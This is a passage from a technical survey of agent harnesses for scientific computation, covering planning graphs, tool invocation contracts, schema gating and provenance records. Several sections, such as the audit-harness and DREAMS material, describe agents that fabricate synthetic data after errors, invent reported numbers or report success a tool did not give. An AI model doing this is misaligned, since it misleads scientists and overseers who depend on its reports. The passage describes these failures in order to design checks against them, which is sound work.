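Wei accepts that this design does not suit open-ended work, such as researching a topic and writing a survey, and recommends a free loop or a changeable graph for those tasks. The design also takes more engineering, with an estimated 3,300 to 6,500 lines of code compared with 300 to 500 for a simple loop. If the plan is wrong, several parallel steps may waste time and money before anyone notices.

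Graph Harness has not been implemented, so there are no results on whether its benefits outweigh these drawbacks. Wei did review 70 open-source agent projects and checked some of them for agents stuck in repeated failures. This happened in three of the four graph-based projects checked, but in none of the seven that used state machines, where code fixes the permitted transitions. The samples are very small and the judgements subjective, but they suggest that drawing a graph is not enough if the agent can keep changing it.

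Completing the graph after measuring the data is a much smaller concession. For the HLA region, Balis and colleagues planned 100 parallel jobs, then reduced them to 51 after the system counted 166,052 rows. For HBB, the gene involved in sickle cell disease, they reduced 66 planned jobs to one because there were only 136 rows. These changes affect the computing resources the run uses, but not the analysis the geneticist approved.

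A hierarchical task network leaves more of the plan undecided at the start. *HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) represents it as T = (V, Eₕ, E_d), where V is the set of tasks. The hierarchy edges Eₕ connect a task to its subtasks, and the dependency edges E_d show which subtasks need results from others. The planner decides how to break down a task only after its prerequisites have returned their results.

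One test question was about an author of a 1993 role-playing-game supplement who later wrote a children's book. The system first found the supplement's four authors, then created a task to check which of them had written the book. A version that had to plan everything in advance did not have those names, so it searched separately for children's authors with game credits and then reconciled the two lists. Both versions got the answer, but planning in advance took five tasks instead of four.

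On 200 web-research questions, the full system answered 92.0% correctly, compared with 90.5% when it had to break down every task at the start. That is a difference of only three questions, which could be chance. Planning in advance had a clearer effect on time, raising the median from 25 to 30 minutes.

The system can also discard a failed network and build a new one, keeping the evidence it has found. It did so on 35 questions and answered 27 of them correctly. Without this option, accuracy fell to 89.5%.

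This planning takes time, and the system was generally slower than a single agent in a free loop on questions that both answered correctly. But it correctly answered 38 questions that the single agent missed, and missed only 12 that the single agent got right. Deng and colleagues also report that the system outscored the single agent on chemistry and physics benchmarks, but they tested the individual parts of the design only on web research.

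Their rule for starting a task can lead to premature conclusions because a task is ready once all its prerequisites are "completed", even if some ended without an answer. Each result is labeled as resolved or open, and the planner can take the label into account, but an open result does not stop the next task from starting. In the inhibitor example, the system could start the report after an inconclusive assay. To prevent this, it would need to check the label before starting the next task.

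### Replanning when results arrive

Baldazzi and colleagues give an example where completing the original plan would have produced the wrong answer. A bank's exposure to one borrower may not exceed 25% of its capital. The original plan found two large borrowers at 16.375% and 14.375%, both under the limit, so a fixed workflow would have reported that the bank complied. But the model identified similarities between the two companies' profiles and added a step to check who owned them. The same fund controlled both, which brought the combined exposure to 30.75%.

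The rule for adding missing tools could not have revealed this problem, because calculating exposures does not require ownership data. Nothing in the graph required an ownership check, and the model ran one only because it noticed a resemblance between the companies. A safer design would make ownership a required input to any verdict on this kind of risk.

The software limits the number of replanning rounds and forbids repeating a call with the same inputs. Within these limits, the model can add tools and write new logical rules for combining tables. A separate program does the calculations.

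The benefit depended on the model. On 278 questions about bank data, the system with GPT-4o gave exactly the expected answer 65% of the time, versus 63% for an agent with the same main tools but neither dependency planning nor the ability to write rules. With the weaker Llama-3.3-70B, the system scored 50% and the simpler agent 58%, mainly because the model wrote rules that ran without errors but meant the wrong thing.

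The full system had a larger advantage on a harder set of questions, some of which required combining up to 1,000 records. On that set, the simpler agent fell from about 70% to about 55%, while the full system stayed at 63% or above. The additional model calls made the full system slower and more expensive to run.

*Rethinking Scientific Discovery in the Agentic Era* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SCION, a system that turns a scientist's goal into a Research Execution Plan. The plan lists objectives, constraints, stages, dependencies, tools and expected artifacts. It also sets checkpoints and fallback conditions, and specifies in advance how intermediate evidence should change the next steps. Depending on the results, the system can branch, retry, stop or refer the matter to someone else.

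Exploratory research can still be partly planned in advance. In antibody screening, for instance, a plan can fix the number of rounds, the size of each batch and the score that counts as a hit, even though the choice of each later batch depends on earlier results. After each round, the system uses all the results so far to choose the next batch. Setting the hit threshold beforehand makes it harder to redefine success after a disappointing round.

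Zheng and colleagues tested SCION on research tasks from ten disciplines, but they never tested the plan separately, so how much it contributes is unclear. They added the system's parts one group at a time, and the average score rose from 22.39 for the basic agent to 23.57 with a coordinator and workers, 25.45 with memory and 29.22 for the full system. The last figure averages each discipline's best score from several rounds, which makes the full system look better than a typical single run would. Adding the coordinator and workers lowered the score in four of the ten disciplines, most sharply in mathematics, where it fell from 27.67 to 21.63.

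### A valid graph for the wrong question

Automatic checks on a graph cannot verify that the steps make scientific sense. Wei gives the example of two alternative repairs to a program, only one of which has to work. If the planner mistakenly requires both to succeed, the graph is still valid, but the system will keep trying to fix a failed repair that it does not need.

An omitted step can be harder to notice, because the workflow may still run without errors. *Domain-Grounded Tool Orchestration for LLM-Guided Scientific Analysis* (Lee, Jourdain et al., 2026) gives an example from a simulation of air flowing over a wing. To find the main features of the pressure field, an expert first smooths out small fluctuations caused by the simulation's grid, then locates the peaks, dips and saddle points. The number of these points fell from 342 in the raw field to 213 after smoothing. The tool that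 locates them accepts either version of the field, so a graph without the smoothing step has no missing input.

Lee and colleagues put ordering rules of this kind into an ontology, a structured file of expert knowledge that the model can consult while planning. They argue that the ontology improves plans, but when they tested GPT-4o-mini with and without it, they found no measurable difference in which tools the model selected.

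The ontology did help the model interpret the results. Its accuracy on 34 interpretation questions rose from 41% to 91% when the researchers gave it the one relevant fact, but only to 56% when they gave it the whole file. Without help, the model tended to describe both smooth flow and flow that had separated from the wing as turbulent. A correct graph can therefore still lead to a wrong conclusion if the model misreads the last tool's output.

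In the HLA question, the project's AFR group includes people of African ancestry living in Barbados and the United States, and its EUR group includes residents of Utah. A geneticist who wanted to compare people living in Africa with people living in Europe would therefore get a valid graph for a different question. The geneticist can avoid this by choosing narrower population codes in the form before the software builds the graph.

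Or suppose the geneticist wants to know whether natural selection on immune genes has caused the two groups to diverge. Populations with separate histories differ across the whole genome, so differences in the HLA region are expected even without such selection. A more informative test would compare the differences in this region with those in comparable regions elsewhere in the genome. The six-step graph has no cycles, every input has a source, and all the steps could run correctly, but it lacks this test, so the report could not support a claim about selection.

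Working backwards from a report on differences in one region would not have revealed the gap, because that report does not need data from other regions. If the report must instead give a verdict on whether the HLA region stands out, working backwards adds the other regions, their filters and a second comparison. The scientist therefore has to state the claim the report should support, and ask what result would count against it, before anyone draws the graph. The agents that Fei and colleagues studied often wrote down such a result, but no software made the report depend on it. Software can enforce a test when the test is a required input to the report.

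## Invocation contracts for scientific tools

Requiring a test as an input to the report helps only if the testing tool receives suitable inputs and cannot return a failed run as if it were a valid result. An invocation contract describes what a tool needs, what must be true before it runs, what it returns and how it reports failure. Here is an invented contract for the tool that runs the assay in the inhibitor example.

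| Part of the contract | What it covers | Assay tool |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Names and types of the inputs | A compound identifier, a protein identifier and a list of concentrations |
| Units and ranges | The values the tool accepts | Micromoles per litre, above 0 and no more than 100 |
| Preconditions | What must hold before the call | A finished protocol and enough of the compound in stock |
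| Effects | What the call changes | Uses up some of the compound and creates a file of readings |
| Output schema | Fields and types in the result | One row per sample, with its concentration and reading |
| Failure states | Ways the call can fail | The instrument stopped, or a reading is missing |
| Authority | Who may approve the call | The chemist, because the assay uses up material |

Most agent systems already have a schema for each tool that lists its arguments, their types and often the permitted values. *El Agente Gráfico* describes a chemistry system of the same name. The system's unit converter accepts only six named units, and its tool for surrounding a molecule with solvent requires at least one solvent molecule.

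Some errors appear only when software compares arguments with one another. Acetic acid has a charge of 0 and, because its 32 electrons are all paired, a spin multiplicity (the number of unpaired electrons plus one) of 1. These are also the default values of the system's main chemistry tool. Acetate, the ion left when the acid loses a proton, has a charge of −1. If the model leaves the charge at 0, the calculation has 31 electrons, which cannot all be paired as a multiplicity of 1 requires. The schema permits each value separately, so the system also checks whether a molecule's charge and multiplicity are physically possible together.

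### When a call is appropriate

A correctly formed call can still come too early or do nothing for the task. Babu and Iyer (2026), in *Contract2Tool*, distinguish a schema, which specifies how to call a tool, from a contract, which also specifies when the call is appropriate and what it makes possible. They define a contract as

c = (R, E, ρ, k)

Here R is the set of things the tool requires, E is the set of things it produces, ρ is a risk label and k is an optional cost estimate. The idea of describing actions by their preconditions and effects comes from automated planning, where the STRIPS program used it in 1971.

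Let S be the set of things the agent already has. A tool is ready when R ⊆ S, and a successful call changes S to S ∪ E. In the inhibitor example, S contained reported values and a protocol but no checked estimate, so a reporting tool that requires a checked estimate would not be ready.

Writing contracts by hand takes time, so Babu and Iyer had language models infer them from each tool's name, schema, documentation and logs of past calls. They then used the contracts to decide which tools an agent could see at each step. They tested this with 100 invented tools and 102 tasks involving calendars, email and files, and averaged the results over four models.

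| Tools the agent could see | Tasks completed | Wrong-tool calls per task | Premature calls per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 77.5% | 1.46 | 0.027 | 26,172 |
| Five keyword matches | 62.0% | 2.27 | 0.032 | 4,482 |
| Filtered by current state | 62.0% | 2.20 | 0 | 4,648 |
| Filtered by reference contracts | 99.0% | 0.01 | 0 | 2,532 |
| Filtered by inferred contracts | 98.0% | 0.02 | 0 | 2,528 |

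The inferred contracts worked almost as well as the benchmark's reference contracts, and the whole difference came from one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. But the experiment provides little evidence about premature calls, which were rare even when the agent could see every tool. Filtering tools by the current state eliminated premature calls, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with no filter. Contracts improved results mainly by hiding tools that did not help with the task. With contracts, the agent saw an average of one tool per step, so the filter largely determined which tool it used.

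Logs were more useful than documentation for working out what a tool produces. The documentation for calendar search suggested that it returns a list of events, but the next tool needed the identifier of a particular event. Contracts inferred from documentation made the right next tool visible at 84.1% of steps and left the agent with no visible tools at another 7.8%. Contracts inferred from logs made the right tool visible at every step.

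That perfect score came under favourable conditions. The logs mostly recorded correct runs in the same benchmark, the tools returned mock results, and Babu and Iyer had fixed the vocabulary for preconditions and effects in advance. Laboratory software has no such agreed vocabulary, and a log of successful runs may never show the conditions under which a tool fails.

### From proposal to result

The contract's list of effects is a promise, so software also has to find out whether a call kept it. Menzo, Roman and colleagues (2026), in *HEPTAPOD*, describe a framework for particle physics that shows how this can work. One of its tools runs Pythia, a program that simulates the particles emerging from a collision. A call goes through these steps:

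1. The model chooses the tool and fills in its runtime fields: the path of a configuration file, the number of collisions to simulate and, optionally, a random seed.
2. The software injects state fields that the model never sees, such as the location of the workspace, default paths and information from earlier steps.
3. The software checks the types of the model's values. If the number of collisions is not an integer, the model gets an error and Pythia does not start.
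4. If the system asks for approval, a user accepts or rejects the call.
5. A wrapper, which is ordinary code around the external program, runs Pythia.
6. The wrapper returns either a success, with the status "ok" and the path of the new file, or an error that names the failure and gives details that may help to fix it.

The model does not write paths itself, so it cannot mistype them. It also does not have to search a long log for signs of failure, because the wrapper detects crashes and unmet preconditions and reports them in a standard form.

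The model still chooses the configuration file, and a type check cannot detect a wrong choice. In their main example, Menzo and colleagues simulate a hypothetical particle, the leptoquark, at three masses. A path to the file for the wrong mass would still pass the check. The software reduces this risk by recording the mass alongside each output file, so later steps can look it up. A tool to check that the configuration files agree with one another is planned but not yet part of the system.

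HEPTAPOD explains when to use a tool mainly in a written description that the model receives with the schema. The model may not follow this description, whereas Babu and Iyer's filter hides a tool until its preconditions hold. A physicist can also read and correct HEPTAPOD's configuration files before the simulation starts.

A program can also end normally without producing anything useful. Ren, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *CyberNeuro*, present a workbench for brain imaging in which a model's statement of success does not count as evidence that a computation ran. A language model plans the work, but ordinary code makes the binding checks at three points:

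- Before the run, it checks the tool's identity, the parameters, the input types and the output location.
- Also before the run, it checks permissions, the risk of overwriting files, network use and whether the required software is available.
- After the run, it checks that the program ended normally and that the expected files exist, open correctly and meet conditions specific to brain imaging. It also looks for output from a demonstration mode that could pass for a real result.

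If an input is missing, the task's status is "blocked". If the program reports no error but produces no genuine result, the status is "failed_artifact_validation". The system can attempt repairs, but every revised command must go through the checks again.

Ren and colleagues tried 28 pipelines. Twelve passed, 14 failed with the chosen input or software environment, and two could not start because external software was missing. The separate statuses show that more than half did not work. The trial does not show how often a model would have reported those failures as successes without these statuses.

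### Checking calls together

CyberNeuro connects its planner to its tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The protocol standardizes how programs offer tools to agents, including the types of input each tool accepts, so developers do not have to build a new connection for each pairing of agent and tool. CyberNeuro handles enforcement separately, through its own rules on permissions and validation.

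The protocol's typed interfaces also cover only one call at a time. *Talk Freely, Execute Strictly* (Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from materials research in which three valid calls form an invalid workflow. The first loads a dataset, the second trains a model on some of its columns, and the third uses the model to design a material. Each call's arguments can be correctly typed even if the chosen columns don't exist in the dataset or the model predicts different properties from the ones the design step needs.

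Their remedy is to check the composed workflow before any step runs. The software confirms that the graph has no cycles, every parameter has a value, the tools are available, and each step's output suits the next. This catches the missing columns only if the software can read the column names in advance. If an earlier step creates the columns during the run, the check has to wait until that step finishes.

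Strickland and colleagues call a system "schema-described" if it has schemas but allows actions that bypass them. In a "schema-gated" system, nothing can run without passing the schema check. The model has conversational authority, so it can interpret the request, suggest actions and ask questions, but the validation software has execution authority.

In the paper's sample dialogue, a user asks for a superalloy with low chromium. The system searches a registry of approved workflows, and the user picks one. The system then retrieves the list of required parameters, and the user supplies them. If one is missing or has the wrong type, the system asks about it and does not start the run.

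Later the user asks for a different way of testing the model's predictions. The system changes only that parameter, checks the whole request again and reruns the workflow. The two requests are structured records that differ in a single value, so the user can easily see what changed.

One sample request sets the maximum for chromium at 12.0 without giving a unit. Percentages by weight and by number of atoms differ in an alloy, so the workflow's schema has to specify which applies. Otherwise the request could pass a type check and still lead to the wrong alloy.

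A laboratory can use the same record to decide which calls to approve. For example, it could let some people run a workflow but reserve certain tools or parameter values for others, because a call's risk depends on the situation as well as the tool. Babu and Iyer likewise recommend that people review risk labels, because the labels depend on the user's intentions and permissions.

The main drawback is that a gated system can run only what its registry contains. New research often needs an unregistered method, and someone must then write and maintain a schema for it. Strickland and colleagues have not yet tested the full design. They based it partly on interviews with 18 industrial experts, all recruited through Intellegens, a company that sells machine-learning software and employs eight of the ten authors.

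### Typed nodes in El Agente Gráfico

*El Agente Gráfico* applies contracts to the steps inside a tool. Its quantum-chemistry tool is a graph with one node for each kind of calculation. The definition of a typed node lists the inputs it accepts, with their types and limits, and the nodes that may run next. After geometry optimisation, for example, the run may continue with a frequency calculation, a study of how the molecule absorbs light or an analysis of its properties, or it may end.

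A small language model, the controller, chooses among these options. It receives a summary of the user's request, one-line summaries of earlier steps, the latest result and a description of each option. It returns its choice, a short reason, a confidence between 0 and 1, and the inputs for the next node. The software checks this reply before running anything. If the reply is invalid and more than one next node is possible, the run ends with an error because a guess could start the wrong calculation.

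Large objects, such as the matrices that describe a molecule's electrons, stay in the computer's memory and pass directly from node to node. The controller receives only a line such as the calculated energy. Keeping these objects out of the model's context saves tokens and prevents the model from miscopying a number in a matrix.

The drawback is that the model cannot notice anything odd in data it never sees. Menzo and colleagues store simulated collisions as text partly for this reason. The full files stay on disk, but the model can open a few records and look for implausible values.

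One of the system's test problems is to predict the pKa of an acid in water. The pKa measures how readily an acid gives up a proton, with lower values for stronger acids:

pKa = [G(A⁻) + G(H⁺) − G(HA)] / (RT ln 10)

G is the Gibbs free energy of the ion A⁻, the proton H⁺, or the intact acid HA; R is the gas constant; and T is the temperature. The system therefore has to calculate free energies.

It begins with geometry optimisation, which moves the atoms until the forces on them are close to zero. The resulting structure may be a true minimum, like the bottom of a valley. It may also be a saddle point, like a mountain pass, where the energy falls in at least one direction. A frequency calculation can tell them apart. Each vibration has a frequency

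ω = √(k/μ)

where k is the curvature of the energy along the vibration and μ is the effective mass of the moving atoms. At a minimum, every k is positive. At a saddle point, at least one k is negative, which makes the frequency imaginary.

In the pKa example, the controller chose the frequency calculation because the free energies required vibrational corrections and proof that the structure was a true minimum. The software checked the inputs and ran the node. If a frequency is imaginary, the graph provides another node that tries to remove it and reoptimises the structure.

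The permitted successors did not force this choice, because the controller may end the run after any node once it judges the request complete. The instruction to follow an optimisation with a frequency calculation appears only in the node's written description. The step is hard to skip when a user requests a free energy, since the corrections come from the frequencies. But if a user asked only for the molecule's shape, the run could end at a saddle point without an error. To enforce the check, the graph would have to require a confirmed minimum before returning any structure.

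### How well the typed graph performed

The system's developers compared it with El Agente Q, their earlier system, which divided the work among several agents. The test had six university-level chemistry exercises, each with two levels of difficulty. The new system attempted every version ten times. With Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the main model in both systems, the averages were as follows:

| Measure | El Agente Q | El Agente Gráfico |
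|---|---|---|
| Score | 88.25% | 90.94% |
| Model requests per task | 168.4 | 9.1 |
| Tokens per task | 1,649,616 | 284,036 |
| Model cost per task | $4.67 | $0.92 |
| Time per task | 1,827 seconds | 404 seconds |

The difference in scores is small. People scored El Agente Q, while GPT-4o scored the new system on the same criteria. If GPT-4o was slightly more lenient, that could account for the whole improvement.

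The 80% reduction in cost is too large to dismiss in this way, but the comparison does not show what caused it. The new system replaced several agents with one, added typed nodes, kept large objects out of the prompts and used different chemistry software. The developers also adapted the exercises to that software. Any of these changes could have affected cost or speed.

The request count probably excludes calls to the controller. With GPT-5 as the main model, runs averaged only 3.3 requests per task, even though two versions of the exercise involved 16 and 20 molecules, each with its own graph and its own choices of what to run next.

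Performance also depended on the main model, even with typed nodes. With the same tools and controller, scores from the GPT-4o grader ranged from 87.6% for MiniMax-M2 to 98.5% for GPT-5.

Even GPT-5 was not fully reliable. The developers counted a run as successful if its numerical results were all correct and it scored above 90% on the grading criteria. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

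P(at least one of three succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)³

P(all three succeed) = p³

GPT-5 succeeded in 82% of runs. The probability that at least one of three runs would succeed was 0.99, but the probability that all three would was 0.54. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, these probabilities were 0.82 and 0.08. Repeated attempts help a chemist who can recognise the right answer, but a chemist who has to rely on a single run needs individual runs to have a high success rate.

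A more direct test of the contracts would give the same model the same chemistry software with and without the typed graph. The developers did this informally with GPT-5, running a free-form coding agent once on each of two exercises. Both times, the agent left out the frequency checks, which the typed graph makes available as a separate node, and used far more tokens than the typed system. In the pKa exercise, it combined energies inaccurately and reported −5.0, outside the accepted range of −2.70 to 1.50. Two runs are too few to estimate how often such omissions and errors occur.

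### Valid calls to unsuitable methods

A contract can reject an impossible charge or a missing file, but a call that meets every condition may still use the wrong method. The chemistry tool in *El Agente Gráfico* runs its calculation for a molecule in a vacuum if the model does not name a solvent method. That default is sensible for some questions, but for a pKa in water it would run the calculation under the wrong conditions without producing an error.

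The model can also choose the wrong object of study. In the harder version of an exercise on ring-shaped molecules, GPT-4.1 often built cycloalkenes, which contain a double bond, instead of the cycloalkanes the task called for, which have only single bonds in the ring. Both are real molecules, so the software accepts either. The assay contract has the same weakness, because it accepts the identifier of either the mouse protein or the human one.

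Once developers know about these mistakes, they can write preconditions that prevent some of them. For example, they could require the protein's species to match the species in the question. Strickland and colleagues accept that schemas cannot ensure that a method is scientifically appropriate, and leave the user to judge assumptions, data quality and the validity of models.

In the easier pKa exercise, an agent can make valid calls, confirm both minima and receive full marks for a value that would badly mislead a chemist. The task is to find the pKa of acetic acid from two calculations with a specified method. The grading criteria treat about 22 as the correct result and accept roughly 19 to 25, although the measured value is 4.76. At room temperature, one pKa unit corresponds to about 1.36 kilocalories per mole, so the calculated free-energy difference is off by about 24 kilocalories per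 mole.

The agent's task in the harder version is to calibrate the method against three acids with known pKa values before predicting the pKa of a fourth. A contract could require this calibration before the agent reports any pKa, but only if the contract's author already knows that the uncalibrated method is unreliable.

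## Recording intermediate results and their lineage

If an agent reports a pKa of 4.8 for acetic acid, the number may come from a calibrated calculation or from a textbook value in the model's training data. A chemist can't tell which from the number alone and needs its lineage, the chain of artifact versions and steps that produced it. Software has to record this chain as the work happens, because an agent's later account may describe the steps it planned instead of the steps it ran.

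### What to record about each result

A long conversation log may contain an artifact's lineage, but other software cannot easily find it there. Keeping a separate record for each artifact solves this. Here is an invented record for the fitted estimate in the inhibitor example.

| Field | Example | What someone can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Estimate, version 2 | Which of several estimates the report uses |
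| Content hash | 7e1c…, calculated from the file's bytes | Whether the file has changed since |
| Producing step | Curve fit, second attempt | Whether a tool made the file |
| Inputs | Readings, version 2 | Whether the fit used the repeated assay or the failed one |
| Parameters | A curve with four adjustable values | Whether the settings suit the question |
| Status | Finished; control check passed | Whether later steps may use it |

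The common hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit fingerprint, or hash, and changing one reading in the file produces a different hash. The hash cannot replace a record of what was tested, because assays of two different proteins could each return a file containing only the word "inactive", and the two files would have the same hash.

When a model chose a step, Alnasir would also link that decision to its later consequences. The models covered would include classifiers and other numerical models, which have no prompts to save.

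### Histories that only grow

*A Content-Addressed Workflow for Reproducible DANTE Gravitational-Wave Anomaly Analysis* (Cirfeta, 2026) describes an append-only history for DANTE, a program that looks for unusual signals in gravitational-wave detector data. In an append-only history, software adds new entries but never changes or deletes old ones. Each attempt at a step gets a new identifier and its own folder, and the software records the attempt's start, files and end in a ledger. If the process stops unexpectedly, the ledger marks the attempt as interrupted, and a retry is recorded as a new attempt. The software may overwrite its progress display, but it never treats that display as scientific evidence.

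Suppose the control in the inhibitor assay failed four times and passed on the fifth run. If the record includes all five runs, the chemist can ask whether the fifth passed by luck, which would be hidden if each run replaced the last. *Audit-Grade Harness for Agent-driven Scientific Computation Workflows* describes a harness that logs every action, partly because agents sometimes produce plausible synthetic data when an outside source returns an error. The log would show the error just before the synthetic data.

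The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published a shared vocabulary for these records in 2013, called PROV. Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, define three basic types:

- An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as one version of a file.
- An *activity* takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. Fitting a curve is an activity.
- An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. The term covers people and organisations as well as software, so the chemist is a PROV agent too.

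PROV also names the relations between them. An activity can "use" one entity and "generate" another without the second deriving from the first. Moreau and Missier give the example of an artist who mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. An agent may likewise open the assay readings and then write its report from the abstract alone. The log would show that the reporting step used both files, but not which one the conclusion came from. Recording the source of the conclusion requires a separate link between the claim and its evidence.

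In *PROV-AGENT*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) extend PROV to cover prompts, model calls and responses. They apply it to a planned system for a metal 3D printer, in which GPT-4o chooses the settings for each layer partly from its choices for earlier layers. An engineer who notices a strange choice can use the record to trace it back to the prompt and the sensor data, or forward to every later layer it affected. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, so the researchers demonstrated these searches on an imitation of the workflow. They did not measure how often the searches find the cause of an error.

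### Correcting a source table

*PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) illustrates the use of lineage with a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart. The blogger traces the chart to a government dataset and finds that one postal area is missing. The agency issues a second version, and the chart's maker draws a new chart from it. The blogger can then check which dataset the chart in the article came from. In this example, someone has to notice the new dataset, but workflow software can react to a correction automatically.

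Take the HLA comparison of European and African populations, and add a step that counts the variants in the region using only the variant file. The project then corrects its sample list because one person was in the wrong group. The software responds as follows:

1. It saves the corrected list as version 2 and keeps version 1.
2. It looks up which steps used version 1, finds the two filters, and marks their outputs stale.
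3. It follows the edges onward and marks the comparison and the report stale.
4. It reruns the two filters, then the comparison, then the report, and saves each result as a new version.
5. It leaves the variant file and the variant count alone, because neither depends on the sample list.

A stale result stays on file because readers will need it to understand the old report. PROV uses the term "invalidation" for the end of an entity's existence, as when a fire destroys a painting, not for staleness.

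This procedure can mark too many outputs as stale. If the correction moved a person between two East Asian groups, both filters would return the same people as before, but the procedure would still mark all four outputs as stale. *EA-Graph* (2026) describes a memory for coding agents that avoids this by recording the particular values and logic behind each verified claim. In its tests, tracking whole files instead flagged most of the program behaviours. A claim can also be "unprovable", meaning that a dependency has changed but the new content has not arrived. The HLA comparison would be unprovable if the project announced a correction before publishing the new list.

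A test of invalidation should therefore penalise both kinds of mistake. *PACMI* (2026) has 100 cases, each with a chain of three memories that new evidence may undermine and a related memory that is still valid.

### How execution lineage decides what to rerun

Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, give a rule for deciding whether an old result is still usable. They call their approach execution lineage. Each step *v* has an identity

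kᵥ = h(σᵥ, xᵥ, {kᵤ for every direct prerequisite *u*})

where h is a hash function, σᵥ is the step's specification and xᵥ is a hash of its inputs. If the identity matches a stored one, the software restores the stored output. Otherwise it runs the step again. Because each identity includes the identities before it, a change to the sample list changes the identity of every step that depends on it, however distant.

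The formula includes the identities of earlier steps, so an upstream change triggers a rerun even when the intermediate output stays the same. In the inhibitor example, correcting a typo in the literature table would require a new assay even if the redesigned protocol were identical to the original. Comparing content hashes of the two protocols first would avoid wasting compound on that assay.

Rosen and Rosen tested the approach on a policy memo about expanding a health system's remote appointments, running each condition three times with GPT-5.2. In the first test, they changed material about staff recruitment that the memo did not depend on, so the right response was to leave the memo unchanged.

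| System | Memo unchanged | Recruitment material added to memo | Input tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free loop | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 11,655 | 33.5 s |
| Free loop, told what had changed | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 11,694 | 55.0 s |
| Execution lineage | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 382 | 7.9 s |

Telling the model what had changed did not help it recognize that the change was irrelevant. The lineage system had the dependency graph and a plan of what to recompute, so its perfect score mostly shows that the software followed the graph. If the graph had been missing an edge, the system would have kept an outdated memo.

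In the second test, the researchers edited the recommendation criteria to require that the expansion be budget-neutral in its first year. All three systems added the requirement to the memo, but only the lineage system kept the memo consistent with the intermediate documents, scoring 1.0 for consistency against 0.5 for both loops. However, the loops had a single model call to rewrite the memo, so they had little chance to update anything else. The lineage system was the slowest this time, at 73.6 seconds compared with 38.7 and 31.1, because it regenerated the documents one after another.

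### Current data and outdated plans

An agent can have the corrected data and still act on a plan made from the old data. In an example from *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026), one agent plans a shipment, and then the customer cancels. A second agent retrieves the latest plan and the latest requirement, follows the plan and ships the order. Both records are the newest of their kind, but the plan was based on the earlier requirement.

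In 30 runs with no checks, only 3 of the agents carrying out a plan had an outdated copy of the requirement. In 15 runs, the agent had the revised requirement and still took the wrong action from the old plan.

Chen and colleagues then tested what information a validator needs to catch this. An existing validator that had only the second agent's session log missed all 30 conflicts, because that agent had never read the old requirement. When they gave the same validator the versions from which the first agent had made the plan, it caught all 30, so the improvement came entirely from the recorded lineage.

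Their own system, PlanFence, stores links to those versions with the plan and requests a new plan if any version is out of date. It completed all 30 live tasks correctly. A system that checked only for fresh data completed none, but it could not have succeeded, because it refreshed its data after the agent had chosen an action. In a fairer version, the agent saw the new data first and changed its action in 28 of 30 tasks. That version also completed none, because a later agent was still reading the old requirement and undid the correction.

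### Records inside the files

Workflow engines often keep lineage in a central database, so a result is easily separated from its lineage when someone copies it elsewhere. Anderson, Lofstead and colleagues (2026), in *TRACEs*, store the record inside the artifact instead. As soon as a step finishes, a small program on the same computer writes a record into the container that holds the output data. The record lists the container's identifier, its inputs, the command, the software and the time. In six test configurations of two to eight computers, every output had a complete record.

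The researchers used these records to investigate why the number of genetic variants ranged from 4 to 790 across eight sets of *E. coli* sequencing data that had gone through the same seven-stage workflow. The records showed that all eight analyses used the same reference genome, software containers and commands. Only the sequencing data differed, so the researchers could trace the spread to the data without rerunning anything.

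Lineage could not distinguish a biological difference from a technical one, which would take another analysis. The datasets differed in read length, number of reads and proportion of duplicates, but the bacteria also came from a 50,000-generation evolution experiment, so some may really have accumulated more mutations. Anderson and colleagues also did not establish how much time and storage the records took, because every run had them switched on.

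### Rerun, or adopted and verified

The final receipt of the DANTE workflow lists all 15 stages as verified, each with the label "ADOPTED_VERIFIED_EXISTING". The software took the existing files, confirmed their hashes and reran each stage's validator on them, but it did not rerun the calculations. A reader could easily misread "verified" as meaning that someone had repeated the whole analysis.

These checks show that the files are unchanged and still meet their acceptance conditions. They could not reveal a mistake in the original calculation that the validator also misses, so Cirfeta claims no new discovery about the 10,942 candidate signals in the catalogue. If the receipt were marked only "verified", an agent summarising it might report that an independent run had reproduced the signals.

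Reusing old results often makes sense because rerunning a long analysis can take a lot of time and computation. DANTE's software hashes the files again each time it reuses them, so an old "verified" label is never enough alone. It also defines a run so strictly that moving the files to another folder gives the run a new identity.

### Five failures in a materials agent

The University of Michigan's *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness* lists five recurring failures in an early version of DREAMS, an agent that runs materials simulations. The agent's developers have since been building a chain of records and checks whose parts address different failures.

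| Failure | What addresses it |
|---|---|
| The agent invents a final number | Every reported number must cite a stored tool result, and only a tool call can create one |
| The agent invents an input for a later step | A sensitive parameter must cite an earlier result, and software checks that the result exists and the values match |
| The agent does the arithmetic itself | Special maths and extraction tools require the text a number came from and compare the two |
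| The tool returns "no" and the agent reports "yes" | A second agent, the judge, compares the report with the stored result; a supervisor agent lists in advance which results the report must include |
| The agent reuses an outdated value | The judge examines where the value came from and whether that source suits the present study |

The protection against outdated values looks weakest. An outdated result still exists and its value still matches, so it passes both automatic checks. The judge then has to detect that it no longer applies. Marking descendants stale, as in the HLA example, would let ordinary code detect this. The checks on inputs also cover only the parameters a person has marked as sensitive.

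The agent must also give a reason for every parameter and say which study the call belongs to, which gives the judge something to compare with the source. For example, the judge can reject a setting for one kind of numerical grid if the agent cites a test of a different setting.

The developers tested the judge with five models on 62 legitimate results and 83 convincing fakes. With fable-5, it approved 3 fakes and flagged 1 legitimate result. With sonnet-4-6, it approved 1 fake but flagged 10 legitimate results. These error rates are probably too low, because the developers used the same cases to refine the judge's instructions. They don't report how often the five failures occur with and without the chain. In one run, the judge used about 10% of all tokens.

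### How errors add up over ten steps

Small error rates become serious in a long workflow. If a result needs ten steps and each is correct with probability 0.95, then

P(all ten correct) = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

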